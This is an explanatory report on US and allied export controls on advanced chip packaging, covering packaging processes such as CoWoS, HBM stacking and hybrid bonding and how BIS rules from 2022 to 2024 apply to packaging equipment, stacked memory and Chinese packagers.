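# US and Allied Export Controls on Advanced Chip Packaging

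## What advanced packaging is and how export controls work

Chipmaking starts with front-end work, which forms circuits on a round silicon wafer. Back-end work includes cutting the wafer into pieces, called dies, and assembling, packaging and testing them. For decades most packages held one die, and the industry treated packaging as a cheap service that came after the real manufacturing. Advanced packaging joins several dies, often with stacked memory, so closely that they work as one chip. Nearly every leading AI processor now uses it.

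Since October 2022, the United States has issued a series of rules restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The rules first covered front-end manufacturing and now also cover packaging. They change often, and the latest major revision took effect on 19 November 2026. A packaging company's legal obligations can depend on whether a shipment takes place before or after that date.

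### From wafer to finished package

The best-known packaging method for AI processors is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. A foundry makes chips that other companies design. In CoWoS, processor dies and stacks of memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with wiring but no transistors. The interposer sits on a substrate, a small board that connects the package to the rest of the computer. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the steps for the main variant.

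The foundry first makes the processor dies, checks them on the wafer and cuts them apart with a dicing machine. It makes the interposer separately, from a blank wafer. A lithography machine marks the positions of the through-silicon vias (TSVs), which are vertical electrical connections through the silicon. An etching machine cuts deep, narrow holes, deposition machines line them with an insulator and a thin film of metal, and a plating machine fills them with copper. The foundry then repeats deposition, lithography, etching and plating, and uses a polishing machine to remove excess metal, to build the flat wiring that will connect the dies. These steps use the same classes of machine as ordinary chip fabrication, so an export control on etching or plating machines can affect packaging even if it never mentions packaging.

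The memory usually comes from another company. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory dies stacked vertically on a base die, with TSVs carrying power and data up the stack. SK hynix, the South Korean memory maker, says it forms the TSVs during wafer fabrication, after the transistors and before the metal wiring. It puts solder bumps on the front of the wafer, glues that side to a carrier wafer to prevent warping, and grinds the back down. It then adds bumps to the back, separates the dies with a dicing machine, and stacks them on a base wafer with a bonding machine. After moulding the stacks in resin, the company cuts them out and ships them. An HBM4 stack, the current generation, has more than 20,000 TSVs and 16,148 bumps on its base, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

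Each added layer increases the risk that a stack will be defective. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified calculation. If each bond succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a stack with eight bonds will have no failed bonds about 92 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 85 per cent for a stack with sixteen bonds.

Assembly then begins with a flip-chip bonder, which turns each tested die face down and sets it on the interposer wafer. A reflow oven melts the solder to form the joints. Resin fills the gaps under the dies, and a moulding machine encases them. The packaging company then turns the wafer over and grinds the interposer to a thickness of about 100 micrometres, which exposes the copper ends of the TSVs. It adds larger solder bumps there, cuts the wafer into units and bonds each unit to its substrate. Testers from companies such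 as Advantest and Teradyne check parts during assembly and at the end, because one bad die can make everything attached to it unusable. Yole Group's *Advanced packaging is the engine driving back‑end equipment growth* lists the Dutch firm Besi and South Korea's Hanmi among the suppliers of bonders, and the Japanese firms DISCO and Accretech among those of wafer preparation equipment and TOWA among those of moulding machines.

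The bonds come in several kinds. Microbumps are tiny solder joints, typically on copper pillars, that connect a die to the interposer or one memory die to the next. *HexaMesh* (2022), a paper on chip layout, gives their pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring bumps, as 30 to 60 micrometres. In mass reflow, an oven melts all the microbumps on a wafer at once. In thermocompression bonding, a machine presses and heats each die in place. SK hynix considers this method reliable where the gaps are small, but slow because the machine has to hold each die under heat and pressure for a time. Samsung and Micron nonetheless bond their HBM this way, layer by layer, while SK hynix forms the joints of a whole stack in one batch.

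Hybrid bonding uses no solder. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues, 2026), two of whose authors work for Besi, describes the process. Polishing machines flatten two surfaces of copper pads set in insulator, a plasma treatment activates them, and a hybrid bonder aligns them and brings them together. The insulators stick together on contact, and heating then joins the copper. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) reports that the polished surface may vary by only about 0.2 nanometres, and that one particle smaller than a micrometre can leave a gap across many pads. With this method, TSMC achieves a pitch of 6 micrometres. AMD's MI300 processor uses hybrid bonding to stack its logic dies before they go into a CoWoS package. HBM4 does not need it, because the body that sets memory standards raised the permitted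 height of a stack, leaving room for microbumps.

### Why designers combine dies

A lithography machine can expose only a limited area of the wafer at once, and a conventional die cannot be larger than that area. *The Chronicle of TSMC CoWoS* (Nenni, 2026) reports that interposers approach this limit at 800 to 900 square millimetres. A designer who wants more circuitry than fits in one exposure has to split it across several dies.

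A second reason to split a large die into smaller ones is yield, the share of dies that work. Suppose defects land at random, with an average of one per ten square centimetres. The chance that a die of *A* square centimetres has no defects is e^(−0.1*A*), which is about 45 per cent for a die of eight square centimetres and 67 per cent for one of four. Splitting the larger die in two therefore saves a good deal of silicon, but only if the maker can test the halves before joining them, because two untested halves are both good 45 per cent of the time, the same as the undivided die.

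The bandwidth of nearby memory probably matters most for AI. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a language model's processor reads the model's weights from memory again, and it often spends longer waiting for data than calculating. HBM shortens the wait by sending data over many wires in parallel. According to a 2025 analysis by Patel and colleagues, a single stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, has more than a thousand wires to the processor beside it. An interposer can hold wiring that dense, but a circuit board or an ordinary substrate cannot.

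Chipmakers limited to older processes have more reason than most to combine dies, because they fit fewer transistors on each square millimetre. A design with a given number of transistors therefore reaches the exposure limit sooner and needs more dies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that firms may get around controls by grouping several older-process chips in one package. However, joining dies does not make the individual transistors faster or more power-efficient, and some of the more ambitious plans are untried. Researchers in China propose using hybrid bonding to stack 14-nanometre logic on domestic memory, but Tom's Hardware found no foundry there that had demonstrated mass production.

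### Who packages chips

Foundries used to hand finished wafers to packagers, which assemble and test chips for other companies. In the rules they are called outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies, or OSATs. The largest include ASE of Taiwan with its subsidiary SPIL, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China. CoWoS blurred this division of labor because making an interposer requires front-end machines that a foundry already owns. Packagers had similar methods by 2023, but Patel, Xie and Wong noted that these companies had to buy the interposer from a foundry such as UMC.

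Foundries also had a financial advantage. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC*, cites estimates that TSMC spent $3.6 billion on advanced packaging plants in 2022 and Intel spent $4 billion, while ASE's capital expenditure was $1.7 billion and Amkor's was $908 million. He adds that packagers earn thin margins and must discard expensive silicon if a step fails. TSMC nevertheless wanted packagers to do more of the work because it could not meet demand alone.

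One processor may thus pass through a memory maker's plant, a foundry and a packager, each in a different country. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that, since January 2025, US rules have required foundries and packagers that ship certain advanced logic chips to start from the presumption that the chips are controlled.

### The vocabulary of US export controls

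The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods and goods with both civilian and military uses. The regulations apply to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. They cover software and technical know-how as well as hardware.

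An exporter first works out whether its product has an ECCN, a code for an entry on the US control list. In 3A090, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for finished goods; a B would mean production equipment, a D software and an E technology. Paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful data-centre chips and 3A090.c covers HBM. The code and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The EAR sorts countries into groups so that each rule doesn't have to list them individually. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Chip rules often add Macau by name.

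A licence requirement still allows exports that BIS approves. BIS may review applications case by case or start from a presumption of denial, and how strict a rule is depends largely on which policy applies. A licence exception lets an exporter ship without applying if the transaction meets conditions in the regulations.

Many of the relevant factories are outside the United States, and BIS reaches them through foreign direct product rules. These apply US controls to some goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains in its preamble that each rule targets a specific combination of items, destinations, end users or end uses. A machine built in Malaysia may therefore need a US licence for one Chinese customer but not for another.

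The Entity List names foreign parties that need a licence to receive specified goods. BIS attaches footnotes to some entries, and Footnote 5, created in December 2024, brings certain foreign-made goods under US control when a party with that footnote is involved. Traditionally, the restrictions have not applied to a subsidiary that is a separate legal entity unless BIS listed it too. In September 2025 BIS adopted a rule extending them to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties, but suspended it as part of a trade truce with China. According to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026), the suspension now ends on 10 January 2027.

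### Four kinds of control

The simplest export controls apply to an item, whoever the buyer is. Since December 2024, a company has needed a licence to send a controlled HBM stack to China, and the same rule covers certain packaging machines. However, Patel and colleagues observed in 2025 that HBM already inside a processor package could still go to China if the processor itself stayed under the performance limits.

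An end-use control depends on what the recipient will do with the goods. It can require a licence for a product that would otherwise need none, if the exporter knows of the restricted use. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) lists the development and production of chipmaking equipment among these uses. If an American firm sells an ordinary component from the control list to a Chinese toolmaker, knowing that it will go into a new machine for etching TSVs, the sale could therefore need a licence even if the component's ECCN would otherwise allow it. On 19 November 2026 BIS added a different kind of end-use control, on chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world that give companies headquartered in China, Macau or other D:5 countries more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that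 this control can apply even to chips already installed, if the data centre's customers change.

Exporters find a control on a named party easier to apply, because they can check a list. SJSemi, a Chinese packager that works on HBM for Huawei, is on the Entity List. The American foundry GlobalFoundries sold it more than $17 million worth of chips without a licence and received a penalty that Patel and colleagues considered light. But such a control covers only the parties BIS has found and listed.

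The last kind of control applies to people. Under section 744.6 of the EAR, US persons, who include American citizens wherever they live, need a licence for certain activities that support advanced chip production in China, even if no American product is involved. For example, an American engineer employed by a foreign toolmaker might service the machine that etches TSVs in a Chinese factory for advanced memory. Etching TSVs is part of wafer fabrication, so the control is clearly relevant. If the engineer worked instead at a plant that only assembles and tests finished dies, the need for a licence would depend on whether packaging counts as "production" of an advanced chip.

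## How the first chip controls treated packaging, 2020 to 2023

The October 2022 and October 2023 rules on chip production in China did not cover most packaging. An American engineer generally did not need a licence to service machines in a plant that only assembled and tested finished dies. The exemption depended on whether a packaging step altered a chip's "technology level". The rules do not define that phrase, and it is hard to apply to newer methods that use front-end machines for packaging.

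### Where production ends

The October 2022 rule restricted supplies to any "semiconductor fabrication facility" in China that made advanced chips, and exporters wanted to know whether this included packaging plants. In January 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) defined a facility as a building where production at the restricted technology level takes place. It added that later steps at assembly, test or packaging plants "that do not alter the technology levels are not covered".

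That October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the exemption into the regulations through *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which took effect in November. Under the new section 744.23(a)(2), an exporter needed a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it knew the recipient would use the item to develop or produce chips in a building in China or Macau where "advanced-node" chips were produced. The requirement covered items with no entry on the control list, such as screws and tubing.

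Three kinds of chip counted as advanced-node:

- logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre process or finer, or with non-planar transistors, in which the current flows through a channel that stands up from the silicon surface;
- flash storage chips with at least 128 layers;
- DRAM, the working memory used in HBM, with a half-pitch (a measure of how tightly the cells are packed) of 18 nanometres or less. BIS changed this test in December 2024.

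An exporter that knew a building made chips, but not whether they were advanced, still needed a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology on the control list. BIS presumed denial in most cases, but it presumed approval if a foreign product outside US jurisdiction could do the same job, or if the plant belonged to a company based in the United States or a listed partner country and was not majority-owned from China or another D:5 country.

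The packaging exemption is in paragraph (a)(5). It excludes assembly, testing, packaging and other back-end steps from the meaning of production in (a)(2) if they "do not alter the integrated circuit technology level". An exporter who was unsure could ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

Without this exclusion, the controls would have covered packaging, because the EAR's general definition of production includes integration, assembly and testing. One company had complained to BIS that its post-production test equipment needed a licence only because it was in a covered building, even though testing has no bearing on what makes a chip advanced. Another argued that testing was not production at all. BIS rejected the second argument because its definition of production includes testing, but it used the exclusion to address both complaints. BIS exempted testers that screen finished devices, but not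 instruments used to control deposition or lithography during fabrication.

The controls on US persons in section 744.6 received the same exclusion, along with one based on the employer. Americans working for a toolmaker based in the United States or a listed partner country no longer needed a licence under these provisions, even to service machines in an advanced Chinese fab, but those working for a Chinese toolmaker still did.

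### Hard cases

A Chinese plant might receive finished 7-nanometre dies and bond four of them to an interposer. The package may match a more advanced processor in performance, but each die still has 7-nanometre transistors. BIS defined advanced-node logic by its process and transistor design, not its speed, so "technology level" most naturally refers to process and transistor design too. On that reading, the plant is exempt. If higher performance alone changed the technology level, the exclusion would cover little advanced packaging, since advanced packaging is usually done to improve performance.

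Flash memory might be an exception, because its definition is based on the number of layers. A manufacturer that bonded two 64-layer memory wafers into a single chip would arguably have made a 128-layer chip through bonding alone.

Whether the controls covered a plant that etches TSVs depended on what it etched and when. SK hynix forms the TSVs for its HBM after the transistors but before the metal wiring, when the wafer is still unfinished. In a note to its separate control on toolmaking, BIS described front-end production as running from a blank wafer to a completed wafer with the chips still on it. If the same boundary applies here, etching TSVs for HBM is front-end work, and the controls would have covered a Chinese plant doing it on DRAM of 18 nanometres or less.

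An interposer also starts as a blank wafer, but it has no transistors or memory cells and so fits none of the three definitions. A building that made only interposers would probably have escaped the control, even if it used the same etching and plating machines as an advanced fab. A plant that etches TSVs through wafers with finished circuits is harder to classify. The transistors do not change, which favours the exclusion, but the chips are still on the wafer and the etching machine is a front-end type. An exporter supplying such a plant would have had good reason to ask for an advisory opinion.

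In its January 2023 answers, BIS treated each building on a campus as a separate facility, but covered all of any building that contained both restricted and unrestricted production lines. This gave chipmakers that also package chips a reason to do so in a separate building. Location mattered less after October 2023, because the exclusion applies to the production step rather than the building. A bonder used only to assemble finished chips would be exempt even inside an advanced fab, but a polishing machine used on both interposers and advanced logic wafers would not be.

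However, the exclusion applies only to "production", and the control also covers "development". The EAR's definition of development includes assembling and testing prototypes and running pilot lines. Read literally, the rule would require a licence for a bonder used in an advanced fab to try out a new package, but not for the same bonder used in volume production. The control did not apply to a building where only development took place.

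### Machines used for packaging

Chinese toolmakers benefited from a similar exemption. Section 744.23(a)(4) restricted the supply of goods on the control list for developing or producing front-end equipment in China. BIS wanted to stop China from building its own front-end toolmaking industry, which would have made the restrictions on fabs obsolete. The section did not cover equipment used exclusively in back-end steps, so an American firm could sell a listed component to a Chinese maker of bonders if no other restriction applied. It could not sell one for an etching machine designed to serve both fabs and interposer lines, because such a machine is not exclusively back-end.

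The machines that BIS added to the control list in October 2023 were mostly for making transistors and their wiring. One new entry covered machines that etch holes in insulating materials, if the holes are less than 100 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. TSVs go through silicon and are typically several micrometres wide. The new plating entry covered cobalt, whereas TSVs contain copper. BIS also said that its entry for wafer-cleaning machines was not meant to cover polishing machines that clean and dry the wafer.

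A different etching entry could still have covered some packaging tools. It applied to machines with pulsed radio-frequency power, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements. The entry did not specify the size of the hole or, unlike the entry for etching insulators, the material. A TSV etcher with all three features would have needed a licence for export to China, whatever the buyer planned to do with it.

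### Performance density and smaller dies

Separate controls applied to finished processors. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of chips that combined high computing performance with fast connections to other chips, and Nvidia responded by selling versions in China that had slower connections. A year later BIS replaced the test with two simpler paragraphs, 3A090.a and 3A090.b, which dropped connection speed and added a limit on performance density for chips below the top performance level.

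Total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800. An exporter divides that score by the chip's "applicable die area" in square millimetres to get the density. The limits for chips designed or marketed for data centres were as follows.

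| Entry, October 2023 version | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Suppose a designer has a processor with a score of 6,000 and 800 square millimetres of logic. Its score alone puts it in 3A090.a. If the designer divides it into three equal chips and sells them separately, each scores 2,000, below the 4,800 threshold. But each has a third of the area, so the density is still 7.5 and all three remain in 3A090.a. To get below both density limits, each chip would need more than 625 square millimetres of logic, or about 1,900 in total. The buyer would pay for more than twice as much silicon to get the same computing power.

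Dividing the processor into four chips works better, because each scores 1,500, which is below the lowest threshold, and density no longer matters. But if the designer joins the four dies in one package, their scores add up to 6,000 again. The rule thus left much more room for buying many small chips and linking them on circuit boards than for using advanced packaging to reassemble a controlled processor from smaller dies.

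The density test also depends on which dies count towards the area. BIS addressed this in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (December 2023). Exporters must count the whole of each logic die with non-planar transistors, including any memory built into it, but must leave out HBM and logic dies with older, planar transistors. A designer therefore cannot lower a package's density by adding HBM, a cheap planar die or an interposer, but could lower it by adding non-planar logic, even if that logic did little computing.

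When a designer stacks logic dies, the applicable area includes every level. Two 400-square-millimetre dies have 800 square millimetres of applicable area whether they sit side by side or one on top of the other. If BIS had measured only the footprint, stacking them would have doubled their performance density and made them more likely to be controlled.

The procedure for chips in 3A090.b was milder. An exporter could notify BIS of a planned shipment to China and learn within 25 days whether the shipment could go ahead or needed a licence application. BIS warned that meeting the technical limits did not guarantee clearance, because it also considered the quantity, the buyer and the intended use.

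### Red Flag 19

These calculations require design data that a foundry or packager may not have. In October 2023 BIS added five "red flags", circumstances that should prompt a company to investigate further before it ships. Red Flag 19 concerned chips with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. Such a chip was likely to be a data-centre processor, so the manufacturer needed to check whether it fell under 3A090. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has about 54 billion transistors and uses HBM.

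A red flag affects what a company ought to know, but does not itself create a licence requirement. A company cannot protect itself by avoiding the facts, because BIS treats deliberate "self-blinding" as a violation. But if the customer supplied false specifications and a plausible explanation, the foundry had to judge for itself how much checking was enough.

The division of work between foundries and packagers made this harder. A foundry that made only the logic die might not know whether another company would later add HBM. A customer could also order two dies with 40 billion transistors each and have a packager combine them. The package would exceed 50 billion transistors even though neither die did. The packager would see both dies and the memory, but might not know how many transistors each die contained.

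The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS said the rule responded to public requests for more due diligence procedures and would help foundries and packagers comply with the controls. The rule presumes that certain logic chips are controlled, and a threshold of 30 billion transistors became relevant to rebutting that presumption.

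### Packagers on the Entity List

In December 2020, before any of these rules existed, BIS put the Chinese packager SJ Semiconductor (SJSemi) on the Entity List, along with SMIC, China's largest foundry, and several related companies. SMIC and another packager, JCET, had founded SJSemi as a joint venture in 2014. BIS cited evidence of dealings between SMIC and companies in China's military industry, as well as China's policy of military-civil fusion, which blurs the line between commercial industry and military programmes. It did not cite packaging technology as a reason.

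From then on, SJSemi needed a licence for everything subject to the EAR, but BIS presumed denial only for items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. It considered other applications case by case. These terms were better suited to restricting a foundry than a packager, because ordinary bonders and testers also work on older chips.

Companies asked BIS to name more plants of concern so that each exporter would not have to investigate the same customers separately. BIS agreed that listing was preferable where possible but said the list would never be complete. In October 2023 it added 13 entities, including the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads, for using American goods to develop large AI models and AI chips for defence purposes. BIS marked them with Footnote 4, which extends US controls to certain foreign-made goods. A foundry or packager outside China could therefore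 need a licence to supply these designers even though it was not on the list itself.

China's three largest packagers, JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and Huatian Technology, were not on the Entity List at the end of 2023. Because of this and the back-end exclusion, an American company could generally sell them ordinary assembly and test equipment without a licence, as long as the equipment itself did not require one and the sale involved no restricted party or use.

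## The December 2024 controls on packaging equipment and stacked memory

On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted machines and software designed specifically for advanced packaging. Earlier rules had covered packaging tools only when they matched an entry written for chip fabrication. BIS also began requiring a licence to send HBM to China, explaining that Chinese AI chips relied on imported stacks. Most of the requirements applied from 31 December 2024.

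The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended and clarified these provisions in January 2025, including the equipment entries and the definition of advanced DRAM. It then corrected the licence requirement for 3A090, effective 11 February 2025. The thresholds below are the original ones from December 2024, and a company planning a later shipment has to check them against the current control list.

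### Etching machines and design software

Three entries directly concern advanced packaging. A company needs a licence to send any item they cover to China, Macau or another D:5 country, whoever the buyer is.

| Entry, December 2024 version | What it covers | Technical tests, all of which must be met | Packaging step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B001.c.4 | Machines designed to etch TSVs | Removes more than 7 micrometres of silicon a minute; depth varies by no more than 2 per cent across the wafer; holes at least 10 times as deep as they are wide | Making the holes |
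| 3B001.c.3 | Dry etching machines that reveal TSVs | At least two independent radio-frequency sources and two independent gas sources; adjustment for uneven wafer thickness; a way to detect when the vias appear | Exposing the vias from the back of the wafer |
| 3D992.b | Software for combining several dies in one chip | Floor planning; co-design or co-simulation of die and package | Designing the package |

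BIS believed that the 10:1 ratio in 3B001.c.4 described the TSVs in advanced packaging but not those in older products. A hole 10 micrometres wide and 100 deep would just meet it. The tests for speed and uniformity narrow the entry to machines suited to mass production. A machine that etches 8 micrometres a minute would finish that hole in 12.5 minutes. One that etches 7 micrometres a minute would take just over 14 minutes and fall outside the entry, because the speed must be more than 7, yet eight of the slower machines could do the work of seven of the faster ones. The entry also doesn't specify how wide a hole the exporter should use when measuring the speed, although etching usually slows down in narrower holes.

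The machines in 3B001.c.3 are used later, after the manufacturer has filled the vias with copper and ground down the back of the wafer. Grinding leaves the wafer slightly uneven. A reveal etcher compensates for this as it removes the last of the silicon covering the vias, and stops at a precise depth. BIS considered these features necessary for high volumes and high yields. However, in the CoWoS process that Patel, Xie and Wong described, grinding itself exposes the vias. A Chinese packager using this process would not need the controlled machine, though it might have to discard more wafers.

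BIS described the software entry as covering programs for complex three-dimensional layouts that can also simulate signal loss and electromagnetic interference. The entry's wording is broader and covers programs that can plan where the dies go and can design or simulate the dies and package together, so a program for placing two dies side by side might need a licence. The rule also covers software keys, so a supplier now needs a licence to send a renewal key to a Chinese designer who bought such a program before the control existed.

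BIS considers applications for these items case by case if the buyer does not make advanced-node chips and nothing else about the sale would require a licence. But it told exporters to investigate when a factory that makes older chips orders equipment too advanced for its needs. An interposer plant has an ordinary reason to buy a TSV etcher even though it makes no transistors, so its supplier would benefit from documenting what the plant produces.

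### Machines restricted for listed companies

BIS put many other chipmaking machines into two new entries, 3B993 and 3B994. It believed that these machines helped factories make advanced chips but also had legitimate uses in older production, so it did not require a licence for every sale to China. An exporter needs one when the buyer is a company with Footnote 5 on the Entity List. BIS added 140 entities to the list. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), it gave the footnote to nine of them and to seven companies that were already listed. BIS slides describe the footnote's foreign direct product rule as being for "fabs of concern".

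Some of the machines in 3B993 and 3B994 help make the DRAM dies in an HBM stack, though none has packaging as its stated purpose. DRAM stores data in tiny capacitors. 3B993.c.2 covers machines that etch the holes for these capacitors, if the holes are less than 40 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. 3B993.d.4 covers certain machines that deposit the capacitors' insulator.

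A third entry, 3B993.c.3, could cover some TSV etchers. It is a looser version of the older etching entry in 3B001: the gas valves may take up to 500 milliseconds to switch instead of 300, and the wafer holder needs only 10 separately controlled temperature elements instead of 20. The entry does not specify the material or hole size. A TSV machine too slow to fall under 3B001.c.4 might therefore fall under this entry. The seller would then need a licence to supply a Footnote 5 fab, but usually not to supply an unlisted packager.

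The rule was stricter with Chinese toolmakers because BIS ended the earlier exemption for equipment used exclusively in back-end steps. BIS wanted to spare exporters from deciding which machines were front-end, and to stop toolmakers from ordering parts for back-end machines and using them in front-end ones. As a result, an American firm may need a licence to sell a listed component to a Chinese company developing a bonder, even though it could sell a finished bonder to an unlisted Chinese packager without a licence.

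BIS allowed shipments of some less sensitive goods to Chinese factories that make parts or equipment at the direction of a company based in the United States or a partner country. That permission runs until 31 December 2026.

### Machines made outside the United States

Two new foreign direct product rules extended these restrictions to machines built abroad. The equipment rule covers machines restricted for all of China, including both types of TSV etcher. The Footnote 5 rule applies to transactions involving the listed fabs but covers a wider range of machines, including the assembly and test equipment in 3B991 and 3B992.

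A foreign machine can fall under either rule in three ways: its maker used certain American technology or software, a factory built it with equipment derived from such technology, or it contains a part that a factory made with such equipment. The test for parts matters most, because almost every modern machine contains a chip. BIS found that American tools were very common in chip factories, so it told exporters to treat any chip in a machine as a red flag that the rule applies. Exporters must resolve that red flag before shipping the machine.

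For this purpose, BIS counted assembly, testing and packaging as part of making a chip. A TSV etcher made in Malaysia could therefore come under US control because a packager had used an American tool on a chip in the etcher's controller, even if the foundry had used no American tools. In the end-use control on Chinese fabs, by contrast, most packaging does not count as production.

BIS also changed how it treats foreign machines with American parts. Foreign goods usually fall outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up a small enough share of their value. But a machine covered by the new rules comes under US control if it contains even one American chip of a listed type.

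BIS exempted companies from the equipment rule if they ship from one of 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan, and do not have a parent in China or another D:5 country. It offered the same exemption to companies in any other country with equivalent controls.

The Footnote 5 rule applies even if the listed fab is not the direct buyer. A foreign supplier may need a licence for a part if it knows that another company will build it into a machine that the fab has ordered. But the rule has its own exemptions, so how much more a fab loses depends on where its suppliers are. Suppose it wants a bonder that falls under 3B991:

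- An American or Malaysian company shipping the bonder from Malaysia needs a licence.
- A Dutch company shipping it from Malaysia does not, because companies from the 33 exempt countries need a licence there only for machines in 3B993.
- A South Korean company shipping it from South Korea does not need one either. South Korea is in Country Group A:5, a list of close US partners, and the rule restricts its companies' shipments from home only if the machine is in 3B993 and South Korea has no equivalent control.

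The rule therefore leaves Dutch, South Korean and Japanese toolmakers such as Besi, Hanmi and DISCO largely free to sell bonders, grinders and dicing saws from their home countries to a Footnote 5 fab. When BIS requires a licence, it normally considers the application case by case if an unrestricted foreign machine can do the same job. An American bonder maker could then argue that refusing its application would only send the order to a competitor.

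BIS also created a licence exception for listed fabs that do not yet make advanced-node chips. It lets suppliers send them older equipment, but not machines classified under 3B001, 3B993 or 3B994. The supplier must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation and confirm every year that the fab is not using the machine for advanced-node production. In December 2024, only one listed company was eligible.

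### Bonders, grinders and testers

Most packaging machines remained outside the all-China controls. Some of them appeared on the control list under 3B991 and 3B992, but BIS controls those entries only for anti-terrorism reasons, which do not by themselves create a licence requirement for China.

| Machine | Closest entry, December 2024 version | Scope of that entry |
|---|---|---|
| Thermocompression or flip-chip bonder | 3B991.b.3.b | Programmable machines that make several bonds in a single operation |
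| Hybrid bonder | None by name; possibly 3B991.b.3.b | As above |
| Grinder | 3B991.b.1.k | Machines specially designed to work on the back of wafers thinner than 100 micrometres |
| Dicing saw | 3B991.b.1.k, in some cases | Separating those thin wafers after work on the back |
| Moulding machine | None | None |
| Wafer prober | 3B992.b.3 | Positions probes to within 3.5 micrometres, or tests devices with more than 68 terminals or at more than 1 gigahertz |
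| Tester for logic chips | 3B992.b.4.b | Programmable machines above certain test speeds |
| Tester designed for memory | Excluded from 3B992.b.4.b | None |

These entries predate most current packaging methods, and it is not always clear how to apply them. The examples in 3B991.b.3.b are beam lead, chip carrier and tape bonders. A thermocompression bonder also makes many joints at once, so it arguably belongs there. Another paragraph covers precise die bonders designed for "hybrid integrated circuits". That phrase refers to a type of circuit in which several components work as a unit, not to hybrid bonding.

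The entry for grinders has similar problems. Its thickness limit would cover a machine designed to thin memory wafers to 50 micrometres but not one designed for interposers of exactly 100 micrometres. A note excludes single-side lapping and polishing equipment, so the entry probably also omits the polishing machines that flatten wafers for hybrid bonding.

These details matter when the buyer has a Footnote 5 designation, but not when an American company sells to an unlisted packager, because the company needs no licence either way. The foreign direct product rule for Footnote 5 buyers covers only machines described in specified entries, so it does not restrict a foreign-made moulding machine, even one full of American chips. For the same reason, the rule probably does not cover a foreign-made memory tester. This matters for HBM because makers have to test the memory before a packager bonds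 it to an expensive processor.

### When stacking memory counts as chip production

Under the end-use control on Chinese fabs, even an American moulding machine needs a licence if the supplier knows that the buyer will use it to produce advanced-node chips. The December 2024 rule left the packaging exclusion in place but changed which memory chips count as advanced.

BIS concluded that chipmakers could avoid the old half-pitch limit for DRAM by using more compact cells or by stacking dies, and that the limit did not cover HBM. It replaced the limit with two tests. DRAM counted as advanced-node if each memory cell covered less than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if the memory held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. To calculate the density, a company divides the whole stack's capacity by its footprint, or by the package's area if the stack is in a package.

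Suppose a Chinese company has DRAM dies that hold 16 gigabits each and measure 100 square millimetres, with cells too large to meet the area test. One die has a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre and is not an advanced-node chip. Two stacked dies hold 32 gigabits in the same footprint, a density of 0.32, so the stack is an advanced-node chip even though the transistors and memory cells are unchanged. An eight-die stack reaches 1.28.

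Because stacking alone turns ordinary memory into advanced-node memory in this case, it is hard to argue that stacking is exempt as a step that leaves the technology level unchanged. An American firm supplying a bonder for such a line would probably need a licence. If the dies already have cells small enough to count as advanced, the supplier could claim the exemption on the grounds that stacking does not change their level. But that would control the stacking of older memory more strictly than the stacking of newer memory. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this, since it said it changed the definition especially to prevent new ways of producing HBM.

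The original wording also had a mistake in its units. The limit was in gigabits, but the accompanying note required companies to measure capacity in gigabytes, which are eight times as large. The two-die stack has a density of 0.32 in gigabits but 0.04 in gigabytes. Gigabits are the natural reading because the limit uses them.

Under the new guidance, a bridge or tunnel to a building that makes advanced-node chips is a red flag. Suppliers must treat the two buildings as one unless BIS has issued an advisory opinion that resolves the doubt. The packaging exclusion could still cover an assembly line for ordinary finished chips, but not a line making older chips in the connected building.

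### How the HBM limit works

The HBM control uses a different measure, memory bandwidth density, which is the stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. Stacks with a value above 2 fall under 3A090.c.

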